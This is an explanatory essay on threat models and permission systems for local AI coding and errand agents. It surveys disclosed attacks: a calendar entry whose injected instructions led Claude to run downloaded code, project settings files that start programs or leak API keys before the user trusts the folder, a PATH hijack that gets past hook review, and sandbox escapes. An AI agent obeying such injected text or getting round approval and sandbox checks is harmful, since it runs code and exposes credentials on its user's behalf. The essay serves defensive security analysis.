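# Threat models for AI agents that trust the local user

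## What a local agent can do and who counts as its user

A local agent is an AI model connected to software on a person's own computer so that it can read files, run commands and use online accounts for that person. The best-known ones, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, write and repair software. Others, such as the open-source program OpenClaw, run general errands through a person's browser, files and messaging apps. Security for these programs usually relies on an assumption older than AI, that whoever is using an account has the right to do anything the account can do, so most defences guard against hostile web pages and files. More depends on this assumption for an agent than for a text editor, because an agent takes orders in ordinary language, and several parties besides the person at the keyboard can give it text.

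Suppose, for example, that a developer works on a company laptop, and the company also pays for the developer's account with an AI provider. A coding agent runs in the laptop's terminal. The developer's home folder holds keys to the company's cloud servers, including the ones customers use. Company policy permits using the agent on company code but forbids sending customer data outside the company.

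### From the typed request to the running command

When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the text goes first to the harness, the program around the model that loads settings, asks for permission and carries out the actions the model requests. The harness performs every action the agent takes on the developer's laptop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

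The harness combines the request with the conversation so far and any instruction file it finds in the project, which for Claude Code is normally named CLAUDE.md. It sends the combined text to the model, usually on a provider's servers. The model replies with a structured request to use a tool. Here the tool is the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the command is `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The reply is only text, and the harness still has to determine whether to run the command on the laptop.

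Claude Code runs that check in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents as six steps for developers who build on the harness: hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and last a function that the developer supplies. A deny rule overrides any allow rule, however narrow. If the company denies every command beginning with `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, the developer cannot allow even one harmless `aws` command. Anthropic points out that the harness enforces these rules, not the model, so a sentence in CLAUDE.md can change what the model tries but not what the harness permits.

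When no rule decides whether a command may run, the decision depends on the mode. In manual mode the developer sees the command and approves or rejects it, although a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, runs without a prompt. Since August 2026 most new sessions have started in auto mode instead, where a separate classifier model reviews actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, who caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but the 97% comes from real use. Neither the prompt nor the classifier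 checks the user's identity, so a click on "Yes" approves a command no matter who makes it.

Once approved, the command runs, and the harness sends the output back to the model, which may then call tools to open a source file, edit it and run the tests again. This repeats until the model stops calling tools, so one typed sentence can set off dozens of actions.

### What the command inherits

An operating system gives a program the permissions of the account that started it. When a developer starts the harness and the harness runs `npm test`, the tests run with the developer's permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's reach in the terminal as "Any command you could run". In manual mode, the harness's own file tools ask for approval before going outside the project folder, but Anthropic adds that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the account can.

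Security researchers call this ambient authority. A program can access a file just by naming it, because the permission comes from the account it runs under and not from anything attached to the request. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) lists what agents in cloud environments gain this way. The items include credentials, the right to run commands, network access, and the ability to make changes that outlast the session, and they largely apply to a laptop too. Fixing the failing tests doesn't require the cloud keys in the developer's home folder, but the test script and any package it loads could still read them.

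Goel also built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran it in an environment with secrets stored in its variables. The agent accessed the secrets in all ten runs without safeguards. This shows that such access is possible, but ten runs of a purpose-built agent provide little evidence of how often commercial agents do the same.

The harness normally has no internal barriers to contain a fault in one of its parts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that every stage of a local agent, from the code that assembles the prompt to the code that runs the command, has the same privileges on the machine. A fault in the part that loads an add-on is therefore as serious as a fault in the part that deletes files.

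A sandbox reduces the access an agent inherits from its user. It is a set of operating-system limits on the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. Defaults vary. Codex starts with network access off and lets commands write only in the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and, once turned on, covers only shell commands. Hooks and local MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol) keep the user's full access, according to Anthropic. Barbaste and colleagues found no built-in isolation in five of their eleven systems: Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw. Users do not always know how much their agent is restricted. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, written for its staff and students, lists believing that the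 built-in sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake.

Even a good sandbox leaves some of the access an agent inherits from the user. On Linux, the Codex sandbox that Barbaste and colleagues describe makes the whole file system visible but read-only, so a command may be able to read a key but have no network connection to send it. If the developer allows a connection to the cloud provider, the provider's servers will carry out requests made with that key because it is valid. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that sandboxes in general can protect the host machine without preventing an agent from misusing remote services through legitimate credentials.

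### Threat models and the confused deputy

A threat model states what a system protects, from whom, and which attackers it leaves out. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a proposal for policing coding agents, accepts that the agent can read API keys and passwords on the machine, but requires that they never reach an untrusted remote address. Goel assumes that attackers work through untrusted inputs, such as prompts and repository files, and cannot directly modify the agent's code or the infrastructure under it. Under that assumption, a poisoned README file is in scope, but a program already on the laptop that rewrites the agent is not. Every threat model leaves out some attackers, which becomes a problem when the people relying on a tool don't know which ones.

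A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests need checking because the two sides are not equally trusted. Zhang and colleagues draw three in OpenClaw: where the user's own input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools, and where the agent reaches the network. For each, they identify what data an attacker could send across, what privileged operation would follow, and which component stands in between.

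Prompt injection happens when an agent wrongly follows text in a web page, file or message as an instruction. It is a new form of an old fault, the confused deputy. Hardy named the fault in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, where the operators had given it permission to write. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

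Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters": the user who ran it and the operators who installed it. Both gave it authority, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply. The fault lay in this arrangement rather than in any single line of code. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file but would have none for the billing file, so the compiler could not overwrite the billing file on the user's behalf.

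For coding agents, *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) identifies the two masters as the person who installed the agent and whatever outside file or tool description the agent retrieved last. The agent's position is close to that of Hardy's compiler but worse, because the compiler had two authorities that a better system could have kept apart. A retrieved web page has no authority of its own on the laptop, and an agent that follows its instructions does so using the developer's authority.

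The term "confused deputy" also covers cases where the user requests something they aren't allowed to access. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy by two conditions on a permission relation $R$: the user who gave the order has no access to the target, $(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R$, and the agent does, $(s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$. In its example, an employee asks a company agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent retrieves them from a personnel database that the employee may not open.

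That definition detects nothing when applied to files on the developer's laptop. The operating system's permission table lists accounts, and the user and the agent share one account. Each may open whatever the other may open, so the two conditions can never both hold. They could both hold only if the table listed people, and then someone would have to establish which person is giving the orders.

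### Four meanings of "user"

On a home computer with one owner, the same person sits at the keyboard, holds the operating-system account, is the AI provider's customer and owns the machine. Tools can treat these four roles as one without harm there, but on a work laptop the roles are split between different parties.

The agent is supposed to serve the person at the keyboard, but the software has little information about who that is. If a developer logs in in the morning, anyone who types on the same machine that afternoon can use that login. Some features also allow instructions to arrive when nobody is at the keyboard. Claude Code's Remote Control, for example, connects a web page to a session running on the local machine, so the instructions can come from another room or city.

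The operating system decides which files a program can open based on the account it runs under. This separates the developer from other accounts on the laptop, but it doesn't separate the developer's programs from each other. On Linux, for example, Claude Code keeps its login tokens in a file that only the developer's account can read, so any program running as the developer can read them too.

The account holder is the person or organisation to whom the AI provider issued the login or key. The provider can limit or ban only the account holder. In the example, the account holder is the company, which may have given the same key to a whole team.

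The company also owns the machine, so it can install managed settings that take precedence over the developer's own. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) ranks the agent's controls by strength. Text in a project file is only a request to the agent. Permission rules constrain the agent, and a sandbox does so at the level of the operating system. The user can undo any of these controls, but not the managed policy.

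*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking "whose authority is exercised" each time an agent uses a tool, and for what task, not only which credential the agent presents. Its five layers of authority, from the top down, are the human user, the organisation that configures the agent, the agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. The operating-system account is not one of them. But a laptop checks the account, so the question of whose authority is exercised can't be answered there unless something else records who made the request.

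### The user as victim and the user as attacker

Designers work from two security models, which differ in who the attacker and victim are. In the user-as-victim model, an attacker uses hostile content to trick the agent into harming the person who runs it. In the user-as-attacker model, the user directs the agent against third parties, for example by having it break into another company's server.

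In *The Threat Model for Coding Agents is Backwards*, Pelaseyed (2026), who co-founded an AI security firm, defends the user-as-victim model. Pelaseyed argues that people wrongly assume, as they would with a chatbot, that the user is trying to trick the model into bad behaviour. Users of coding agents "already have legitimate access to everything the agent can do", so the danger comes from the repositories, packages and web pages that the agent reads. This is right for the developer's own files. An agent that refuses to delete a developer's project protects nobody, because the developer can delete it without the agent's help.

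The argument has two weaknesses. Access is a poor measure of the harm a user could do to outsiders, because almost anyone with a laptop and a network connection has the access needed to attack a stranger's server. Most people lack the skill, which an agent may supply. The argument also assumes that the user is the rightful holder of the account, but a thief using the account does not have "legitimate access".

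An explicit request is the best available evidence that an action is acceptable if the user is the potential victim, but it may be the attack itself if the user is the potential attacker. Anthropic treated the user as the potential victim when it made its case for auto mode. The company graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures exclude harm that the user did ask for, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether the agent is safe for its user. The classifier's strictest rules are based on the same model. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets to an outside address, but a user who wants to do so can leave auto mode or run the command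 by hand.

### Who may speak as the user

The model gives considerable deference to any instruction that reaches it as the user's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question the user's authority. On the work laptop, at least six parties can occupy the user's position or come close enough to it to steer the agent.

- The developer types requests. This authority is genuine, but company policy limits it, and the operating system knows nothing of the policy.
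- A cloned project, a copy of code from somewhere else, can bring its own instruction file. Anthropic lists "Your CLAUDE.md files" among the text that the harness adds alongside the user's messages, and in a cloned project a stranger may have written them. The harness at least has a record that this text came from a file.
- Malware under the developer's account can edit the agent's settings or start the agent itself. The operating system attributes both acts to the developer.
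- A colleague can sit down at the unlocked laptop, or send the agent a request through a shared channel if the team has connected one, such as Slack. At the keyboard, the colleague's typing looks the same to the harness as the developer's.
- The employer speaks through managed settings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company doing this to its own staff: Codex must stay inside the sandbox, and unfamiliar network addresses need approval.
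- A thief with the login may have the laptop itself or only a stolen credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats the replay of a stolen credential as a separate threat from the confused deputy, because the attacker uses the credential directly from another context and has no need to mislead anyone's agent. A thief who does reach the agent has no need to mislead it either. Goel describes a compromised user account at a company whose agent carries out the intruder's requests faithfully, with no software flaw involved and no injected text for a filter to find.

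## What tools promise and whom they exclude

Developers of local agents publish security policies that state which reports they will accept as vulnerabilities. For most of these programs, these policies are the closest thing to a written threat model. They generally exclude attackers who already act through the user's account, and there is a good argument for this. Some also exclude remote attackers who get in through something the user installed, which is much harder to justify.

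### Three published policies

OpenClaw has a central control process, the gateway, which receives messages and passes work to the agent's tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Strangers who share a gateway get no protection from one another. Anyone who can edit the gateway's settings folder counts as a trusted operator, and on a laptop that includes malware running under the developer's account.

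By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which its developers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Operators can turn on approvals, which the developers describe as "guardrails for operator intent" because an approval covers the exact request and, as far as possible, the local files it names, but can't account for every way a script might load other code. For a strong boundary, they recommend sandboxes and separate machines or operating-system accounts.

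The maintainers also list the kinds of report that they close without action, including prompt injections that don't get past a policy rule, a login check or a sandbox. A default installation has no approval step and no sandbox, so an injected command may have nothing to get past. The same hostile message can therefore count as a vulnerability in a locked-down installation but as expected behaviour in a default one. OpenClaw's developers say that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They therefore first restrict who may message the agent, then limit where it may act, and assume that the model itself can be manipulated.

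OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, makes fewer promises. OpenCode's *Security*, the policy that ships with its source code, states that the program does not sandbox the agent. Permission prompts are meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing, not to isolate it. The policy advises users who need isolation to run the whole program in a container, a walled-off environment with its own view of the file system. It treats sandbox escapes, MCP servers that the user has configured and malicious configuration files as out of scope.

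Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has moved towards the same position. In October 2025, *How we approach security* described the limit on writing outside the project folder as "a clear security boundary". By June 2026, Anthropic was calling that limit a permission prompt. The newer wording is more accurate and makes clear how much depends on the person who approves. Anthropic makes users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them.

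The security tool grith checks an agent's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, against a set of filters. Its *Threat model*, last updated in May 2026, lists eight kinds of adversary. It covers attackers who plant text for the agent to read and attackers who control a package the agent will run, and it rates both threats as high. It puts an attacker whose code "runs as the grith user" out of scope, explaining that "Userland trust boundary is the kernel's job". Userland means ordinary programs, and the kernel is the core of the operating system.

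That explanation is only partly right, because the kernel does little to separate programs under the same account. If grith leaves this job to the kernel, it may well go undone. An attacker can also easily move from in scope to out of scope. While the agent runs a hostile package, grith can check what the package does. But if the package installs something that starts at the next login, the attacker's code then runs as the user without the agent, which is out of scope. The developers evidently expect such attempts, because they list persistence among this attacker's goals and check for writes outside the project.

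### What research designs trust

Academic proposals treat the model as less trustworthy than the products do, and rely on the software around it for security. Three of them show how much this approach depends on the host machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for enforcing security outside the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the software that runs it to a kernel. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) splits the agent into one process that reasons and another, the engine, that checks and carries out actions.

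| Design | What it trusts | What the attacker can do | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | The host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor that enforces it | Control web pages, documents, project files or tool outputs | Anyone who has already compromised a trusted part |
| Pirch and colleagues | The host, and the pairing process that admits people to the agent | Message the agent, or supply add-ons, files and web pages | Anyone with direct access to the host or its files; attackers of the web management page |
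| Fokou | The engine | Send instructions through any channel, including the user's own, and attack the checks | Anyone who can run code on the host outside the agent, or alter the engine |

These designs define the user's role less clearly than the model's. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and outside content cannot widen it. That rule guards against a hostile web page, but it doesn't explain how the system knows that a user is authorised. One of the paper's principles, "Human Weak Link", covers people who misread a prompt, set a policy too loosely or write a bug. The paper finds this weakness in two of the eleven real attacks it analyses, and the adversaries in its case studies are all outsiders.

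Fokou places the least trust in what the user types. Its engine evaluates each proposed action without considering the reason for it, so a request to delete every file gets the same scrutiny whether the developer typed it or a PDF contained it. But when the automatic checks can't reach a decision, the engine asks the user on every connected channel at once and accepts the first answer. An intruder who can send instructions as the user may be able to send that answer too. Fokou's evaluation fed 280 attack cases straight to the engine, which blocked 98.9% of them in its default configuration. This is good evidence about how the engine sorts requests, but the evaluation didn't test attackers who can approve requests or bypass the engine.

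Pirch and colleagues assume that the pairing process is secure, because anyone who could impersonate an admitted person would defeat every later check. They tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents, mostly with recommended default settings. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, which surprised them because it has a formal threat model. Some of the failures follow directly from that threat model, which includes no promise to isolate people who may message the agent from one another. Several attacks let one such person read or alter another's data. Exclusions don't explain every failure, though. OpenClaw's security audit missed simple variants of the code it was meant to flag, which the researchers attributed to a young codebase that had fallen behind its own security plans. IronClaw, a rewrite of the same idea with security as its main aim, was vulnerable to seven of the attacks. The team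 counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked, so the results show which attacks are possible, not how often they would succeed.

### The case for leaving out local attackers

Malware running under the developer's account can get at the cloud keys without the agent. It can also replace the harness with a copy that shows the usual prompts and ignores the answers. A check inside the harness runs with the same permissions as the malware, so the malware can remove it.

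Let $L$ be everything that the account may do on the machine, and $A$ everything that the agent may do there. The agent inherits its access from the account, so $A \subseteq L$. An attacker who already has all of $L$ therefore gains no new access to the machine by taking over the agent. This argument covers only access, not any skill or speed that the agent might add.

Extra checks also have drawbacks. A password prompt before every session would burden the developer each day and stop only malware whose author had not planned for it. It could also lead users to believe that the agent was safe on an infected machine and to leave keys there that they would otherwise have moved. Maintainers' time is limited too. OpenCode bans people who submit AI-generated security reports because it receives far more of them than it can review. A team with that many reports has reason to exclude attacks that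 it can't stop.

Browser and operating-system vendors took this position long before agents existed. The *Chrome Security FAQ* places such attacks outside the browser's threat model, on the grounds that no application can defend itself against someone who can run software with the user's privileges. Island, which sells a competing browser to businesses, considers this a gap in *The Chromium Security Paradox*, but accepts that it is a deliberate trade-off to focus on threats the browser can control.

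Microsoft draws a similar line one level up in its guide for grading reported flaws. It treats it as a security problem when a local user gains more privilege than they should have, but cases involving administrators, who already hold the highest ordinary privileges, "do not have security concerns by definition".

A vendor can maintain defences against local attackers without promising that they will always hold, as Microsoft does. Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, points out that Microsoft does not treat the line between administrators and the kernel as a security boundary, but still defends it with driver signing, Secure Boot and a list of blocked drivers. Under its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft also intends to fix flaws in some security features that are not boundaries themselves. Mondoo's *Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability*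 gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10 to a recent flaw that lets an authorised local attacker bypass one such feature.

These precedents all exclude attackers who already have the privileges that the attack would give them. But a local user who starts with fewer privileges is still in scope for Microsoft, and no browser vendor dismisses an attack by a web page because the user chose to open the page.

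### The calendar entry

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that Anthropic packages for one-click installation in Claude Desktop, its app for personal computers. On February 9, 2026, the browser-security company LayerX described an attack on them in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. LayerX connected Claude to Google Calendar and to an extension that runs commands on the local machine, then created a calendar entry with plain instructions to download and run some code. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude treated the entry as part of the task, and the code ran without a confirmation prompt.

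LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and asked Anthropic to fix it. Anthropic declined, saying the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). It described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose the servers they run and grant them permissions.

That reply may all be true, but it describes the victim's setup, not the attacker's position. The server was local, but the attacker had no code or account on the machine and no stolen login. The attacker had only a way to get an entry into a calendar that the victim would ask Claude to read, and sending an invitation can be enough for that. Through the agent, the attacker ended up running code as the user. In the notation above, the attacker began with nothing in $L$ and finished with all of it, so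 the case for excluding local attackers doesn't apply.

An Anthropic spokesperson correctly told Infosecurity Magazine that, for the attack to work, the user must have installed the tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts. Prompts would have given the user a chance to see the command. Neither extension had a bug, since one read the calendar and the other ran commands, as advertised.

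LayerX also overstated some things. A score of 10 is for attacks that need no action from the victim, but here the victim had to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. LayerX put the number of affected users at more than 10,000, but did not report how many had both a calendar connection and a command-running extension with its prompts off. The "full system privileges" it described are the privileges of the user's account, as Anthropic's reply indicates, although on a developer's laptop those are enough for an attacker.

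LayerX has the better argument on the main point. The user had separately allowed Claude to read the calendar and to run commands. Neither permission covered running commands found in the calendar, and nobody asked the user about that. Anthropic advised people to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software. That helps against a malicious server, but a careful user who inspected these two extensions would have found nothing wrong with either. The danger came from the combination, as with Hardy's compiler, and Claude chose that combination while it was working.

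According to LayerX, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, Anthropic declined to fix the behaviour because it matched a design that favours autonomy and free combination of tools, which a fix would restrict. Anthropic did not give that reason in its reply to the press, so the claim rests on LayerX's account. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro told The Decoder that an agent should use at most two of four capabilities at once: outside communication, access to sensitive data, untrusted content and long-term storage. He added that in practice agents often use all four, because it makes them more powerful.

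LayerX asked only that users give informed consent at least once before calendar data can reach a tool that runs commands. Users would then have agreed to that data flow, but the consent step may not stop many attacks, because Claude Code users readily approve requests.

CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reported that even Anthropic did not dispute the facts. The disagreement was over whether AI vendors must ship products that are already secure or corporate security chiefs must adjust the settings to suit their business. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who reported the flaw, wanted duties divided explicitly between the two. A threat model could provide this division, but only if it makes clear to customers that they are responsible for choosing safe combinations of tools.

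### Where the line has been since February

Anthropic does not appear to have reversed its answer to LayerX, but its handling of other reports better shows what it will accept. In July 2026 researchers described a way to escape the sandbox of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not consider this a security issue, because the attacker would already need to be running code on the host machine. This is the usual exclusion of local attackers, which Chromium also makes.

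A report about Claude Dispatch had a different outcome. Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a browser extension with control of the claude.ai website could send instructions to the desktop agent as if they came from the user, and click the approval buttons. The browser could be on a different computer from the agent. Anthropic received the report in May 2026, acknowledged it as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman objects that other features, including Claude Code's Remote Control, still let a web session direct an agent on the user's machine.

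Anthropic had also accepted reports about Desktop Extensions themselves. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling Remote Code Execution* describes flaws in three official extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, which malicious text on a website could trigger. Version 0.1.9 fixed them. As in LayerX's test, a remote attacker could run code on the user's machine. The difference seems to be that Anthropic had made coding errors in the official extensions, whereas in LayerX's test Claude combined two working tools that the user had installed.

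If that is the rule, it concerns who is responsible for the faulty part and has little to do with local attackers. It is also hard to apply to extensions that people install from Anthropic's own marketplace. In October 2025 Anthropic told Claude Code users that it "does not manage or audit any MCP servers". By August 2026 its documentation said that it did review connectors. Reviewing each connector by itself would still not have caught the calendar attack, for the same reason that a careful user would not have.

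Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, made a broader exclusion when it said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. It was responding to the security firm Pillar Security, which told it in August 2026 about a flaw that let a remote MCP server run code on a developer's Windows machine when the developer signed in to that server. The developer had to have added the server first, but the server could have been harmless at the time. The Hacker News article *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) points out that an attacker could take over the server later or acquire its domain.

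Yet the error was in software on the developer's side. The server supplied a web address, as it is supposed to during sign-in, and an outdated component in OpenCode handled it unsafely. In 2025, an almost identical bug in another program, mcp-remote, had received a CVE number, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners look for. Anomaly fixed the OpenCode bug on September 28 but described the change as a code cleanup, requested no CVE number and published no advisory. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, reports Pillar's warning that scanners will miss the affected installations and that companies may not know they need to upgrade.

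OpenCode users got more warning about another flaw with much the same effect, which has a public advisory. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) showed in *Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode* that under certain conditions a malicious web page could run code on a developer's machine through OpenCode's upgrade function. Both attacks are equally serious to the developer, and both come from a remote attacker, but the policy excludes one of them only because it came through a server that the developer had added to a settings file.

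Even a single click can shift a risk onto the user. OpenAI's Codex shows a dialog the first time someone runs it in a folder, and choosing to continue loads the project's configuration files, which can run code immediately. The security firm PromptArmor reported this and, according to its *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files*, was told "End-user already accepting the risk". PromptArmor objects that the dialog warns about prompt injection, so a user who clicks "Yes, continue" may not realise that this also applies a stranger's settings.

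## Project files treated as the user's own instructions

The Codex dialog that PromptArmor criticised asks for folder trust, a one-time approval that lets an agent load a project's settings and work in its folder. Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent ask for it too. Some of these settings name a program, which the harness starts with the user's permissions. A developer who clones a stranger's project to look into a bug may therefore run the stranger's program just by opening the folder.

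When a project's settings file names a program, the harness can start it without involving the model. An attacker who controls that file therefore doesn't need prompt injection, in which the injected instruction has to mislead the model and then get past the harness's checks.

### Which settings file wins

Claude Code takes settings from five levels, which Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks from the highest down:

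1. the organisation's managed settings
2. options that the user gives on the command line for one session
3. the project local file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, which holds one person's settings for one project
4. the shared project file, `.claude/settings.json`, which a team stores with its code
5. the user file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, which holds one person's settings for every project

When two levels set the same key, the higher one applies. This works well within a team, because a setting agreed for one project should override each member's general preferences. But below the managed level, the order depends on how narrowly a file applies, not on who wrote it. In a cloned project, a shared project file that a stranger wrote outranks the developer's own user file. Anthropic explains that if the developer has turned off a plugin in the user file and the project file turns it on,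 the plugin stays on until the developer also turns it off in that project's local file.

Permission rules are lists, and lists combine instead of replacing one another, so a project can add allow rules to the developer's own but can't remove the developer's deny rules. The deny rules protect the developer only against commands the model asks to run, because Anthropic matches shell rules against the command text the model writes. Programs that the harness starts from a settings file aren't checked against those rules.

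According to Anthropic, a project's allow rules and most of its environment variables also take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Its deny and ask rules apply immediately, which is safe because they only restrict the agent. A project file can never turn on auto mode, and since version 2.1.257 it can't turn on the mode that skips permission prompts either.

The project local file is an exception. Claude Code applies its allow rules without waiting for trust, as long as Git, the version-control program, isn't tracking the file. It makes this exception because it writes to the file itself when the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again". But even if Git's records show that the file didn't arrive with the project's code, another program on the laptop could have written it.

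### From opening the folder to the first prompt

The table shows what happens to a project's files at the start of a session. The middle steps can all happen before the developer types anything, which matters more than their exact order.

| Step | What the project can supply | Can the project's code run? |
|---|---|---|
| Folder trust | Deny and ask rules | Not by design, though Claude Code had a bug that allowed it until September 2025 |
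| Settings load | Allow rules and environment variables | Not from loading alone |
| Hooks | Commands to run when a session starts | Yes; Codex requires a separate review first |
| MCP servers | A program to start, with its arguments | Yes, once approved, and some project settings have been able to give that approval |
| Environment variables take effect | Values that affect which programs the harness runs | Yes, if the harness runs a program that depends on them |
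| First prompt | An instruction file such as CLAUDE.md | Yes, and the model now takes part |

A local MCP server can run code this early because it is a program on the laptop, and the harness has to start it to get its list of tools. The program can do damage as soon as it starts, even if the model never uses its tools. A remote server is a web service, so the harness can request the list without starting a program on the laptop.

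Environment variables are named values that a program inherits when it starts. One of them, `PATH`, lists the folders where the system looks for a program when given only its name. Changing `PATH` can change which program runs the next time the harness calls `git`, even though the change itself runs nothing.

### Check Point's findings on Claude Code

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) described three attacks that worked through Claude Code's project settings in *Caught in the Hook*. Their employer, the security company Check Point, reported the flaws to Anthropic during 2025 and published them in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three.

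In the first attack, the researchers put a hook in a shared project file to open the Calculator app at the start of a session. The trust dialog at the time included a notice that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected another prompt before the hook ran. Instead, Calculator opened as soon as they accepted the dialog. The hook had waited for consent, but the dialog had not accurately described what accepting it would allow. Anthropic responded in August 2025 by strengthening the dialog's warning. It published an advisory for this flaw too.

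CVE-2025-59536 involved two settings that save teams from approving the same MCP servers one at a time. One approves every server in a project's `.mcp.json` file, and the other approves servers by name. Either setting could be included in a project's own shared file, where it would approve that project's servers. When the researchers tried this, Calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they could answer it. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025 by requiring the user's approval before servers start, regardless of the project's settings.

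CVE-2026-21852 let an attacker steal a user's API key without running any program on the laptop. The variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model, and a project's settings could point it at an attacker's server. Claude Code sent several requests, each with the user's full API key, before the user had answered the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Claude Code now makes no requests until the user accepts the dialog, but Utevsky, in *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, lists the fix as a block on setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in project files. If Claude Code only delays its requests, a project that the user has trusted could still redirect them.

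A stolen key can harm people who never opened the project. Anthropic lets a team's keys share a workspace, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found that someone with just one key could read and delete files that colleagues had uploaded there. In the running example of the company laptop, the company holds the account, so a single developer who opens a folder could expose a whole team's files.

The two attacks with CVE numbers did their damage before the user answered the trust prompt, so refusing to trust the folder would not have helped. Anthropic accepted both as vulnerabilities, but it has been much less willing to accept reports about what happens after the user clicks "Yes".

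### What Codex's hook review covers

Codex has a second check for hooks, which OpenAI built up over several versions, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026). Version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks. Version 0.129.0 began to compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's definition and to skip the hook until the user had reviewed that definition. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. If a project changes a hook's definition, the hash no longer matches and the user has to review it again. Hooks in managed settings are exempt from this check.

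The fingerprint covers only the hook's definition. Suppose that definition tells Codex to run a script, `check.sh`, in the project folder. If someone changes the script after the user approves the hook, the definition stays the same, so the fingerprint still matches and Codex runs the changed script without asking for approval again. OpenAI could include the script in the fingerprint to catch that change, but scripts load other scripts and download packages, so the fingerprint would always leave something out.

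The review also applies only to commands that a project declares as hooks. Datadog's researchers therefore looked for another setting that would start a program, and found one in the project's MCP configuration. A local server's entry can specify a program, its arguments and its environment, so it can do much the same things as a hook. Their test server ran as soon as they opened the trusted project, with no review and no tool call. OpenAI's extra check covered only hooks, but the danger comes from any setting that lets a project start a program on the user's machine.

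Claude Code has no equivalent hook review, but Datadog again avoided hooks, to show that checking a project for them is not enough. Claude Code runs Git at startup to gather information about the project. The test project changed `PATH` so that Claude Code ran the project's own program named `git` instead. That program passed each request on to the real Git, so the session looked normal. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode prompts the user when the model asks for a command that sets `PATH`, even if the rest of the command only reads files, but a project file could make the same change after a single click on the trust dialog.

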